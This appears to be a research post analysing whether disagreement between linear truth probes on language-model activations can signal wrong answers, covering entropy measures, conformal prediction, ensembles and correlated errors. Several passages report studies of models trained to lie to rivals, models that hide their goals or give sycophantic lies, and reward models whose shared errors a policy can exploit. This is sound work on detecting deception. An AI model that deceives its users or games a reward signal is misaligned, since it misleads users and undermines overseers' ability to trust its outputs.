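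These two measures usually agree, but they treat extreme probabilities differently. The pairs (0.60, 0.40) and (0.99, 0.79) both have a range of 0.20, while their divergences are about 0.03 and 0.09 bits. The second divergence is larger because the probability of a "no" rises from 1% to 21%, a large relative change. This sensitivity is useful only if the probabilities are reliable near 0 and 1, where calibration is often least certain because few of the checkable statements with such scores are errors.

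The range and the divergence also behave differently when only one candidate disagrees. If seven candidates give 0.95 and one gives 0.50, the range is still 0.45, but the divergence falls from 0.21 to 0.11 bits. The guarantee for unanimous answers does not depend on how many candidates agree, so a single disagreement should count fully, as it does in the range but not in the divergence.

The divergence is more useful for deciding which flagged questions people should try to answer. If each candidate is equally likely to be the one with the right probabilities, the divergence equals the average information the true answer would give about which candidate is right. Identifying that candidate takes one bit. A label for the first pair would supply 0.71 bits on average, and a label for the second would supply 0.21.

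### When no candidate knows the answer

The third pair, 0.52 and 0.48, shows why a separate test is needed for scores near 0.5. The candidates agree closely, but neither score gives a useful indication of whether the statement is true. A system that relied only on the range would not flag the question and would return what is essentially a guess.

Averaging the candidates would not reveal the problem either, since (0.95, 0.05) and (0.52, 0.48) both average 0.50. The definition of the divergence helps here, because rearranging it gives

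entropy of the average = divergence + average entropy

For the first pair, 0.71 bits of the 1-bit total are disagreement and 0.29 bits are uncertainty within the candidates. For the third, almost the whole bit is uncertainty within the candidates. A developer can therefore set one threshold for the divergence or the range and another for the average entropy. An average entropy above 0.9 bits, for example, would mean that the candidates' probabilities are typically between about 0.32 and 0.68.

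This second test works only if probes give intermediate scores when the model has no answer, and there is evidence that they often do not. Canavan and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems with normative political claims, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the math and intermediate scores to the politics. The researchers measured what share of the variation in the combined scores came from the math. A share of about 50% would indicate equal confidence on both. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no method that used no labels for the task itself reached a share of 60%. Multiplying a probe's scores by a constant would not change this share, so ordinary rescaling is unlikely to help.

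The mixture was artificial, and Canavan and colleagues note that some methods only told the two datasets apart. A claim with no correct answer also differs from a question whose answer is unknown. Still, the result suggests that a confident score is weak evidence that the model has any relevant knowledge.

### Separating disagreement from fitting noise

Two probes can also differ because each was trained on a limited sample. To estimate how much of the difference comes from this, a developer can refit each probe many times on resampled data. In the most common method, the bootstrap, the developer builds each new training set by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, until the two sets are the same size.

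Suppose one candidate gives 0.95 and the other 0.50. If the scores of refitted copies typically vary by 0.03 for the first candidate and 0.05 for the second, the expected noise in the gap is

√(0.03² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.06

The gap of 0.45 is almost eight times the expected noise, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling alone. If the second candidate's copies vary by 0.30, the expected noise is also about 0.30, and the gap is only one and a half times that. In that case, the second candidate's output on this question is unstable. That might still be a reason to abstain, but more training data could resolve the instability, whereas more data of the same kind will not resolve a disagreement between two stable features.

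Refitting an unsupervised probe means fixing the sign of each copy again, and some copies may converge on a different feature. If the copies split into two clusters, they may represent two candidate features. Refitting also cannot detect an error that all the copies share. Experiments are needed to determine how refitted probes compare with frozen ones in practice.

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) develop a formal version of this test for ordinary classifiers. They train several copies of a model with different random starting points, or with one training example left out. For each input, they count the votes for the two most popular answers and calculate the probability of a split at least that uneven if both answers were equally common among all possible copies. If that probability is at most 5%, the ensemble gives the leading answer.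 Otherwise, it abstains.

With five copies, even a unanimous vote is not enough, because five fair coins all land the same way 6.25% of the time. Black and colleagues found that ensembles of five therefore abstained on every input. At least 9 of 10 copies must agree, or 15 of 20.

The tests covered seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine. Among 24 single models that differed only in their random starting points, at least two disagreed on 57% of test cases in a small credit-risk dataset and on 4% to 10% of cases in the others. No two ensembles of 10 or more models gave conflicting answers, but the ensembles sometimes abstained. Ensembles of 10 abstained on 29% of the credit-risk cases and 3% to 6% of cases in the other datasets. With 20 models, those rates fell to 17% and 1% to 4%.

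However, the guarantee only covers consistency. At the 5% level, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer other than the one most copies would give, but the majority's answer may be wrong. On a dataset about doses of the drug warfarin, ensembles of 20 answered 97% of cases, and the reported accuracy implies that about 31% of those answers were wrong.

For truth-like features, it therefore makes sense to run this vote separately for the copies of each candidate and compare candidates only afterwards. If eight candidates had 10 copies each and one candidate disagreed with the rest, pooling all the copies would give a vote of 70 to 10. The ensemble would confidently return the majority's answer, even though the candidate that disagreed could be the correct one.

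### Thresholds from checkable questions

The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1 bits used so far were arbitrary. A more principled approach is to choose an acceptable false alarm rate and find the threshold that produces it. Any flag is a false alarm on a checkable question that all the candidates answer correctly. A developer can calculate the range for each of these questions and set the threshold so that only 1% of the ranges exceed it.

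Suppose 999 checkable questions were held out from training. The developer sorts their ranges from smallest to largest and uses the 990th as the threshold. The range of a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 1,000, so the chance that it is among the 10 largest, and therefore exceeds the threshold, is at most 1%.

This procedure also adjusts for the number of candidates. The range of scores tends to grow as candidates are added, even if they differ only by noise. If each score had independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average range would be about 0.06 for two candidates and 0.14 for eight. A threshold chosen for two candidates would flag far too many questions with eight, but recalculating it on the same held-out questions corrects this.

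The procedure's main weakness is that it controls false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed errors. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate might catch nearly all the frontier questions on which some candidate is wrong, or very few. A developer who can quantify the harm of wrong answers and of abstentions could use those figures to set the threshold instead, but would need to estimate how often each occurs.

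The 1% rate also applies only to questions like the held-out ones. If the 1,000 frontier questions resembled them, the threshold would flag about 10. If it flagged 400 instead, the developer would learn that the candidates behave differently on frontier questions, but not whether this was because the features conflicted or because the scores shifted.

### Conformal prediction and a probe with a third answer

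The ranking argument above is the basis of conformal prediction, a general method for turning scores into sets of plausible answers. It requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, but a mixture of checkable and frontier questions does not.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad apply conformal prediction to a probe that has three possible answers: true, false and neither. For each answer, they compute a score for how badly it fits:

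misfit = (1 − (probability of this answer − highest probability among the others)) / 2

The method compares each candidate answer's misfit with the misfits of the correct answers in a labeled calibration set. An answer stays in the prediction set unless its misfit would rank among roughly the worst 10% of those. The probe gives an answer if exactly one remains, and abstains if none or several do.

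Suppose the 10% cut-off falls at a misfit of 0.6, and a statement gets probabilities of 0.70 for true, 0.20 for false and 0.10 for neither. The misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80, so only "true" is below the cut-off and the probe gives that answer. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the misfits are 0.475, 0.525 and 0.65. Both "true" and "false" are below the cut-off, so the probe abstains.

If the data are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This is an average over all statements, including those on which the probe abstains, so the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers it gives, can be higher than 10%. For example, a true/false probe might abstain on 500 of 1,000 statements by keeping both answers, and be wrong on 100 of the other 500. The sets would contain the correct answer for 90% of the statements, but the selective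 risk would be 20%.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also show what can happen when exchangeability fails. They calibrated an ordinary true/false probe for Llama-3-8B on statements about real cities only, then applied it to statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", about which the model could have learned nothing. A good probe would have abstained on these statements, but most received scores in the regions that conformal prediction had marked as confidently true or false.

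Their own method trains three probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combines their outputs into three probabilities. It also reads the activations at every token of the statement, not just the last. Across 16 open models and three datasets (cities, drugs and word definitions), probes with the third class did substantially better than true/false probes that could only abstain. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, which is some evidence that a single axis between true and false leaves out useful information.

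The third class may not detect ignorance in general. All the "neither" statements contained invented words, so the probe may have learned to recognize unfamiliar names. A frontier question, such as whether a well-known drug treats a well-known disease, might contain no unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their statements need further validation and suggest using facts from after a model's training data ends. *Does It Know?* had already assembled a dataset of this kind from dated news articles. It also extended CCS with an "uncertain" class that needs no labels, and found that filtering out statements in that class improved accuracy on the rest.

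A third answer, "neither", would also make the comparison between candidates more informative. The divergence works the same way with three answers, except that each entropy has three terms. On a question that the model can answer but people cannot, the model's belief might return "true" and the human-belief feature "neither", which is easier to interpret than 0.95 and 0.50. If both returned "neither", that would indicate shared ignorance. Training the human-belief feature to return "neither" would require examples of questions on which people have no opinion, which should be much easier to collect than correct answers to frontier questions.

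## Whether disagreement marks wrong answers: the experiments

Flagging disagreement is useful only if the flagged questions tend to be ones the system would otherwise get wrong. For real probes, this has to be tested experimentally, because the guarantee from learning theory assumes that the list of candidates includes the correct one.

### What a direct test would measure

Researchers could test whether disagreement marks wrong answers by using questions whose answers they know but hold back. They would fit several candidate truth features to one kind of question, such as plain statements about cities, and keep the candidates that do well on held-out questions of that kind. They would then ask a different kind of question, on which the candidates might disagree, as a stand-in for frontier questions.

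It would be useful to know the AUROC of the disagreement score, which is the probability that a random wrongly answered question shows more disagreement than a random correctly answered one. It would also be useful to compare the selective risk, or error rate among the answers given, with that of abstaining whenever a single probe's probability is close to 0.5, at equal coverage. Suppose a system gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and withholding the 300 answers with the most disagreement leaves 70 errors among the other 700. The selective risk is then 10%, half the original error rate. But if withholding one probe's 300 least confident answers left only 56 errors, or 8%, the single probe would be the better choice.

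The comparison matters because whenever two candidates give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one is wrong. Their error rates on such questions therefore always average 50%, even if both guess at random. The open questions are how many errors remain where the candidates agree, and whether one probe's confidence would have identified the errors found through disagreement.

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tests whether disagreement between truth probes marks wrong answers, so the evidence is indirect. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tests a similar rule on a model's written answers. The model answers each question once directly and once in smaller steps, and abstains if the two answers differ. *Telling FIBS* (2026) pools the scores of several probes but does not measure how much they differ. Across eight test models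 that lie about their goals, two such ensembles reached median AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.89, and a single probe reached 0.91.

### What one probe's confidence achieves

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, where they used a single probe for selective question answering. They trained a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual statements and calibrated it with Platt scaling. They then sampled 20 answers from the model to each trivia question. Overall, 55.29% of the answers were correct. The probe gave a probability above 0.5 to 80.26% of all the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct.

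By these figures, only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, and the rejections removed roughly 35% of all errors. A perfect filter that accepted the same share of answers would have reached 69% accuracy, so the probe achieved almost two-thirds of the possible improvement. But more than a third of the answers it accepted were still wrong. A disagreement flag would justify the work of finding more candidates only if it did better than the probe while withholding the same 20% of answers.

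Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy at 70% coverage over surface features such as the length of an answer and the probability of its tokens. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for every token. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), by contrast, whether a probe beat a simple baseline, the entropy of the model's first answer token, depended on the model and on which questions the researchers compared.

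Kirin's experiments also show how easily a probe can succeed by recognizing hard questions. One probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758 on synthetic logic problems. On a second set of problems, it scored 0.683, while a baseline using token probabilities and simple facts about the question (including which option was correct) scored 0.681. The probe did better at comparing two answers to the same question, ranking the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Disagreement between candidates could also rise with difficulty, so a direct test should check whether adding disagreement to an estimate of difficulty improves predictions of wrong answers.

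Another of Kirin's results is more encouraging for using disagreement as a signal. Once the model had produced several finished answers to a question, adding this early probe to a baseline that used their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about whether to abstain. But the agreement was between written answers, which can share an error. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13.4% of the unanimous first-round votes on a set of medical questions were wrong.

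### Two probes that pass the same validation

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) provides the clearest example of candidates that fit the trusted labels and then conflict. The experiments use a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

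In the ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so labels from these trials cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. In the rival trials they are always opposite. A probe that follows the prescribed answer will therefore have an AUROC near 0 for truth on the rival trials, because it ranks them in the wrong order. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer on these trials is one minus its AUROC for truth.

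In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 15 system prompts that gave different instructions about rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe to the ally trials under one reference prompt and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Jayabahu also fitted a new probe to the ally trials under each of those 14 prompts. Under one of them, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the reference probe's was 0.986.

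Jayabahu did not test a disagreement flag, but the rival trials would probably have triggered one. The two probes agreed on the held-out ally trials, where both were right, but ranked the rival trials in nearly opposite orders. This inference could be wrong, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If both probes had given every rival trial a probability above 0.9, they could have ranked the trials in opposite orders while differing by less than 0.1 on each one.

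The example has the largest gap among the 14 prompts. The reference probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across them, while the new probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and under some prompts the two scores were nearly equal. Still, the experiment suggests that one could generate candidates with little effort by fitting the same kind of probe under several prompts and comparing the results on new questions.

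Another of Jayabahu's results is more dramatic but less relevant to abstention. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely on every rival trial. A final-layer probe fitted only to ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs, while a probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The second probe had correct labels for rival trials and about twice as many examples. Fitting it requires those labels, and a developer who had them could immediately rule out the ally-only probe and would not need to abstain.

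A flag that compared probes from different layers might have found a disagreement without rival labels. Ally-only probes from earlier layers of this model also reached 1.000 on rival trials, and only the probes from later layers reversed the order. We can't be sure that an earlier-layer probe and a later-layer probe would both have passed validation, because Jayabahu did not keep these probes' scores on held-out ally trials.

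The game is much simpler than the situations developers care about. Each answer is a single token, and the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe could be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu tried a harder version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma run, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial in the original game had an AUROC as low as 0.282 when applied to the harder version, so a candidate that is correct in one setting may be wrong in another.

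Ally-only probes do not always reverse on rival trials. Two of the trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those trials. Two candidate truth features in these models might have disagreed much less.

### How well truth probes generalize

Whether candidate truth features disagree outside a toy game depends on how truth probes behave on unfamiliar statements. On ordinary facts, probes generalize fairly well and seem to do better with better models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low standard.

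The same study found that probes trained on simple statements could judge answers to exam questions, generally better than probes trained on the exam questions. The signal also seems to come from the model rather than the probe. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. If larger models represent truth more consistently, probes trained on different topics should disagree less often, and a disagreement between them might be more informative. The largest model in this study had 70 billion parameters, so how far the trend continues is unclear.

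Probes generalize worse when the truth differs from what the user expects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on any one of five types of truth works on the other four. The same probes do poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in a dataset that inverts the user's expectations. This resembles the problem of the human-belief feature. A developer with five probes, one for each type of truth, might see them agree on ordinary questions and then all fail on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every type of example, including the lies, did well on all of them, but training it required labels for the lies.

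Existing probes may be varied enough to test directly whether disagreement predicts errors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier linear probes on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts. The probes differ mainly in their training data, and one trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on chat text. Researchers could compare the eight probes' outputs on each question without training anything new.

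### Datasets designed to mislead the search

Searches without labels are more likely to find the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues built datasets around three conditions that could cause this: a feature more prominent than truth, a training set with few examples of one answer, and questions with no correct answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the first condition and Llama 3.1 70B for the third. For the second, they used the 8B model on math problems and both models on computer commands.

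They tested several ways of prompting the model, CCS, and a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which contrast pairs differ most. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which are trained on labels from an easy task (comparing the sizes of two numbers) and then applied to a harder one.

For the first condition, the researchers gave the model a school math problem with one correct and one incorrect solution and asked which was correct. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2.

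Another experiment used statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about factual correctness, every method except the PCA ensembles produced answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. In a similar test on online comments, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except one kind of prompting tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

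In the political example, suppose one candidate feature tracked factual correctness perfectly and another tracked political leaning perfectly. If the two labels were uncorrelated and evenly split, the features would disagree on half the statements. Abstaining on those would prevent every error the political feature would have made, but would also withhold half of the factual feature's answers, all of them correct. Real probes are noisier, and Canavan and colleagues did not measure how often theirs disagreed.

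The second condition is common in safety work, where most of the available examples are harmless. The researchers tested whether the methods could distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. On math problems, training only on correct solutions made CCS and PCA much worse, but training only on incorrect ones did not hurt them. This result surprised the researchers and suggests that the features a search finds can depend on incidental properties of the training data.

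The third condition is the mixture of math solutions and political claims described earlier. No method without task labels was clearly less confident about the politics than about the math. CCS mainly separated the math from the politics, and one PCA ensemble was less accurate on the math. A prompting method that used the model's earlier answers as examples ranked the math solutions well but was also confident about the politics. A supervised probe did much better when trained to score political claims at 0.5, so the activations contained the relevant information.

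Disagreement may add the most on questions of this kind. A single overconfident probe gives no warning, while two candidates with different political leanings would often contradict each other. If both had the same leaning, they would agree and the question would still not be flagged.

The ensembles did not test this. Each combined 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the leading PCA directions, into a single score. One version weighted the members by consensus. The other used each member's AUROC on the easy number comparisons:

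weight ∝ exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

An ensemble member with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counted about 55 times as much as one at chance. The ensembles were more robust to some misleading features, but none reliably did well on any of the three conditions.

A random direction usually carries little information about truth, so most members of such an ensemble are not surviving candidates in the sense used here, and the spread among 128 of them would mostly reflect noise. A more relevant test would discard every member that did badly on the easy comparisons and measure how much the rest disagreed on the hard task. Canavan and colleagues have released their code and data, so this should be fairly easy. It would also address a danger they emphasize, that a method can fail silently in applications where nobody has labels to check it.

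### Early work on probes and model outputs

An earlier paper, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), examined disagreement between a probe and the model's own answer. It used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both far weaker than current models, and three datasets: general yes/no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J. The last row uses a weighted average of the output's and the probe's probabilities.

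| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that such gaps were rarely best explained by models stating things they represent as false, which is how some researchers had interpreted them. Confident contradictions were uncommon on BoolQ and SciQ, and the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and it also had many where the probe was wrong.

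Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers, not from a larger number of confident correct ones. The comparison also favored the probes because they were trained on labeled examples, while the model answered directly without that training. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

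If disagreement between probes follows the same pattern, most flagged questions will be ones where at least one candidate has low confidence. A developer could find many of these from that candidate's confidence alone. Disagreement would add the most information when both candidates have high confidence, but such disagreements were rare in this study. This is only weak evidence about current probes, because the models studied are old and a probe differs from a model's output in many ways.

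### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

The most striking evidence that disagreement tracks error comes from image classifiers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on the same images with different random seeds, then measured how often the two networks disagreed on new images, which requires no labels. If each network has an error rate of e, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2e. In practice it was close to e. In one experiment with ten image categories, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images.

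Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, averaged over training runs, if the full collection of retrained networks is calibrated. For a yes/no question, suppose that 80% of the networks answer "yes". Two networks picked at random will disagree with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Calibration means that among all the questions with this 80/20 split, "yes" is correct 80% of the time. On those questions a random network is wrong 20% of the time, and on the others it is wrong 80% of the time. Its overall error rate is

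0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The proof applies this to every possible split. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between the two rates is at most a measure of the calibration error.

The equality fails if the networks are not calibrated. Suppose "yes" is correct on only half of the questions with an 80/20 split. The networks still disagree 32% of the time, but their error rate rises to 50%. If all the networks answer "yes" and are right 70% of the time, they never disagree, but their error rate is 30%.

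Frontier questions could easily cause this kind of failure because they differ from the training questions. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of such a shift using photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the two rates stayed close for most combinations of training and test style. They differed more when networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Nobody could have identified these exceptions from the disagreement rates alone.

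Kirsch and Gal (2022) make this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. A developer needs labels for new data to check that the networks are calibrated on it, and could use those labels to measure the error rate directly. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, even on familiar data, so the estimate is least reliable in the cases where a developer would most need it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels in the published version of their paper.

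Kirsch and Gal also point out that the theorem does not need several networks. A single calibrated model contains the same information, because its own probabilities imply how often it will be wrong. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect disagreement between retrained copies to identify wrong answers better than the confidence of one calibrated probe.

The result is also difficult to apply to truth probes, because many of them, including Jayabahu's, use logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has only one best solution for a given training set. Retraining with a new random seed would produce essentially the same probe, so the disagreement rate would be close to zero however many errors the probe made. Developers would have to vary the data, the prompt or the layer instead, and the calibration found in collections of image networks might not hold for the resulting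 probes.

Even where the equality holds, disagreement misses many errors. Suppose two probes each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong and disagree on 10%. Exactly one probe is wrong in each disagreement, so disagreements account for half of the probes' combined errors. The other half come from the 5% of questions that both probes get wrong. Abstaining on every disagreement would therefore remove only half of either probe's errors and leave a selective risk of about 5.6%.

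## When all candidates agree on a wrong answer

The guarantee for unanimous answers holds only if one of the candidates is always right. If none is, they can all give the same wrong answer, and the system returns it without warning because it flags only disagreement. Some other kinds of detector can flag an answer even when the candidates agree.

### How the correct candidate can be missing

The model may lack the information needed to answer, in which case no feature in its activations tracks the truth of the statement, and the candidates' scores reflect something else, such as how familiar the statement sounds. The model may also have relevant information that it never connects to the question. A Go program can evaluate positions better than any person without representing any sentences about them, and a language model might predict the results of experiments without representing whether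 a written claim about them is true. A limit on average uncertainty would catch these cases if every candidate gave a probability near 0.5, but probes can give probabilities far from 0.5 even when the model has no information about the subject, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found with invented cities.

Sometimes the model represents the truth but the search misses it. If Poulis and colleagues had searched only layers 4 to 10, for example, their probes would have agreed on wrong answers to negated statements that middle-layer probes handled well.

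A search can also return features that track a mixture of truth and something else. For example, a feature could return "true" only for statements that are both true and widely believed, and give the opposite answer for their negations. Such a feature passes the consistency test that CCS uses. If one of the other two surviving candidates tracked what most people believe and the other tracked what textbooks contain, all three would return "false" for a true claim that hardly anyone had heard of.

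Wrong labels can remove the correct candidate even if the search finds it. If each of the 9,000 trusted labels independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, there is only about a 0.01% chance that they all are. On average nine would be wrong, so the strict rule would discard a perfect candidate and keep a human-belief feature that reproduced the labelers' errors. Rechecking the few labels that a nearly perfect candidate contradicts would catch careless mistakes, but labelers who share a misconception will probably give the same label again.

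The most difficult case is an error in the training text. For much of the twentieth century, doctors attributed stomach ulcers mainly to stress and excess acid, but research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained only on medical text from 1970 would probably have represented the older theory as true, and features tracking what doctors say or what patients say would have given the same answer. Even if developers had searched every layer and correctly labeled every question that people could check at the time, the candidates would still have agreed on the wrong cause. They would also have assigned it a high probability, so a limit on uncertainty would not have helped.

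### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose three candidates each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of questions. Now suppose a common cause makes all three wrong on 8% of questions, and each errs independently on about 2.2% of the rest. Each candidate still gets 10% wrong overall.

| | Independent errors | Common cause |
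|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 86.1% |
| Candidates disagree | 27.0% | 5.9% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Error rate among unanimous answers | 0.14% | 8.5% |

Abstaining on disagreement cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.14% when the candidates' errors are independent, but only to 8.5% when they have the common cause. Even with more candidates, if they had the same weakness, all of them would still be wrong on at least 8% of questions.

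The candidates with a common cause also look better to a developer who has no labels, because they disagree less. Three independent candidates that each err on only 2% of questions would also disagree on 5.9% of them, but fewer than 1 in 100,000 of their unanimous answers would be wrong. The developer cannot tell the two cases apart by their disagreement rate, so a low rate on frontier questions is weak evidence that the answers are reliable.

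### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. Some systems used disagreement as a reason to stop, much as a developer might have a model abstain when truth probes disagree. For example, Swedish State Railways ran two signal-control programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed.

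Much of the case for this approach depended on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, much as a candidate feature has to fit the trusted labels. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been extensively tested.

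Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

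Each test required 241 values, so two programs that failed the same test could still have given different wrong outputs, and comparing them would then have revealed a problem. On a yes/no question, any two wrong answers are the same, so comparing them cannot reveal the error.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual faults more easily than common ones, which often reflect typical human misconceptions. If the same is true of truth probes, screening candidates against trusted labels would remove errors unique to one candidate but leave the errors that candidates share with the labelers.

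The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all addressed one problem. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper makes the fairly modest claim that N-version programming may still improve reliability, but by less than calculations that assume independence predict.

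### Questions that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if the programmers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this by considering how hard each input is. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If developers pick two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

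P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the candidates failed independently, the joint failure rate would be just the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose two programs each fail 40% of the time on half of the inputs and 60% of the time on the other half. Each fails 50% of the time overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together 25% of the time. They actually fail together 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 26% of the time. The difference is small because the inputs vary little in difficulty. It would be much larger if most inputs were easy and almost every program failed on the few hard ones.

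To show the effect on larger groups, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the rest causes up to 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five programs reduces failures by a factor of about 100, but the factor would be more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee used a hypothetical distribution because little data existed at the time.

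The same reasoning applies to truth probes if θ(x) is the share of possible candidates (those a search could return) that get question x wrong. The chance that k randomly chosen candidates are all wrong is the average of θ^k over all questions. This falls as k grows, but never below the share of questions that every possible candidate gets wrong. In the ulcer example, θ is close to 1. Majority voting does worse because, as the group grows, it fails on nearly every question that more than half of the possible candidates get wrong. Requiring unanimity is therefore safer than voting, even with correlated errors, but the system answers fewer questions.

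### Shared errors in reward models and language models

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were an early example of shared errors in AI alignment. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained some groups of reward models with different random seeds for pretraining, and others with different seeds only for fine-tuning. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and varying the pretraining helped more. But every reward model in a group made some of the same errors, so the language model could still exploit those.

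Separate language models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

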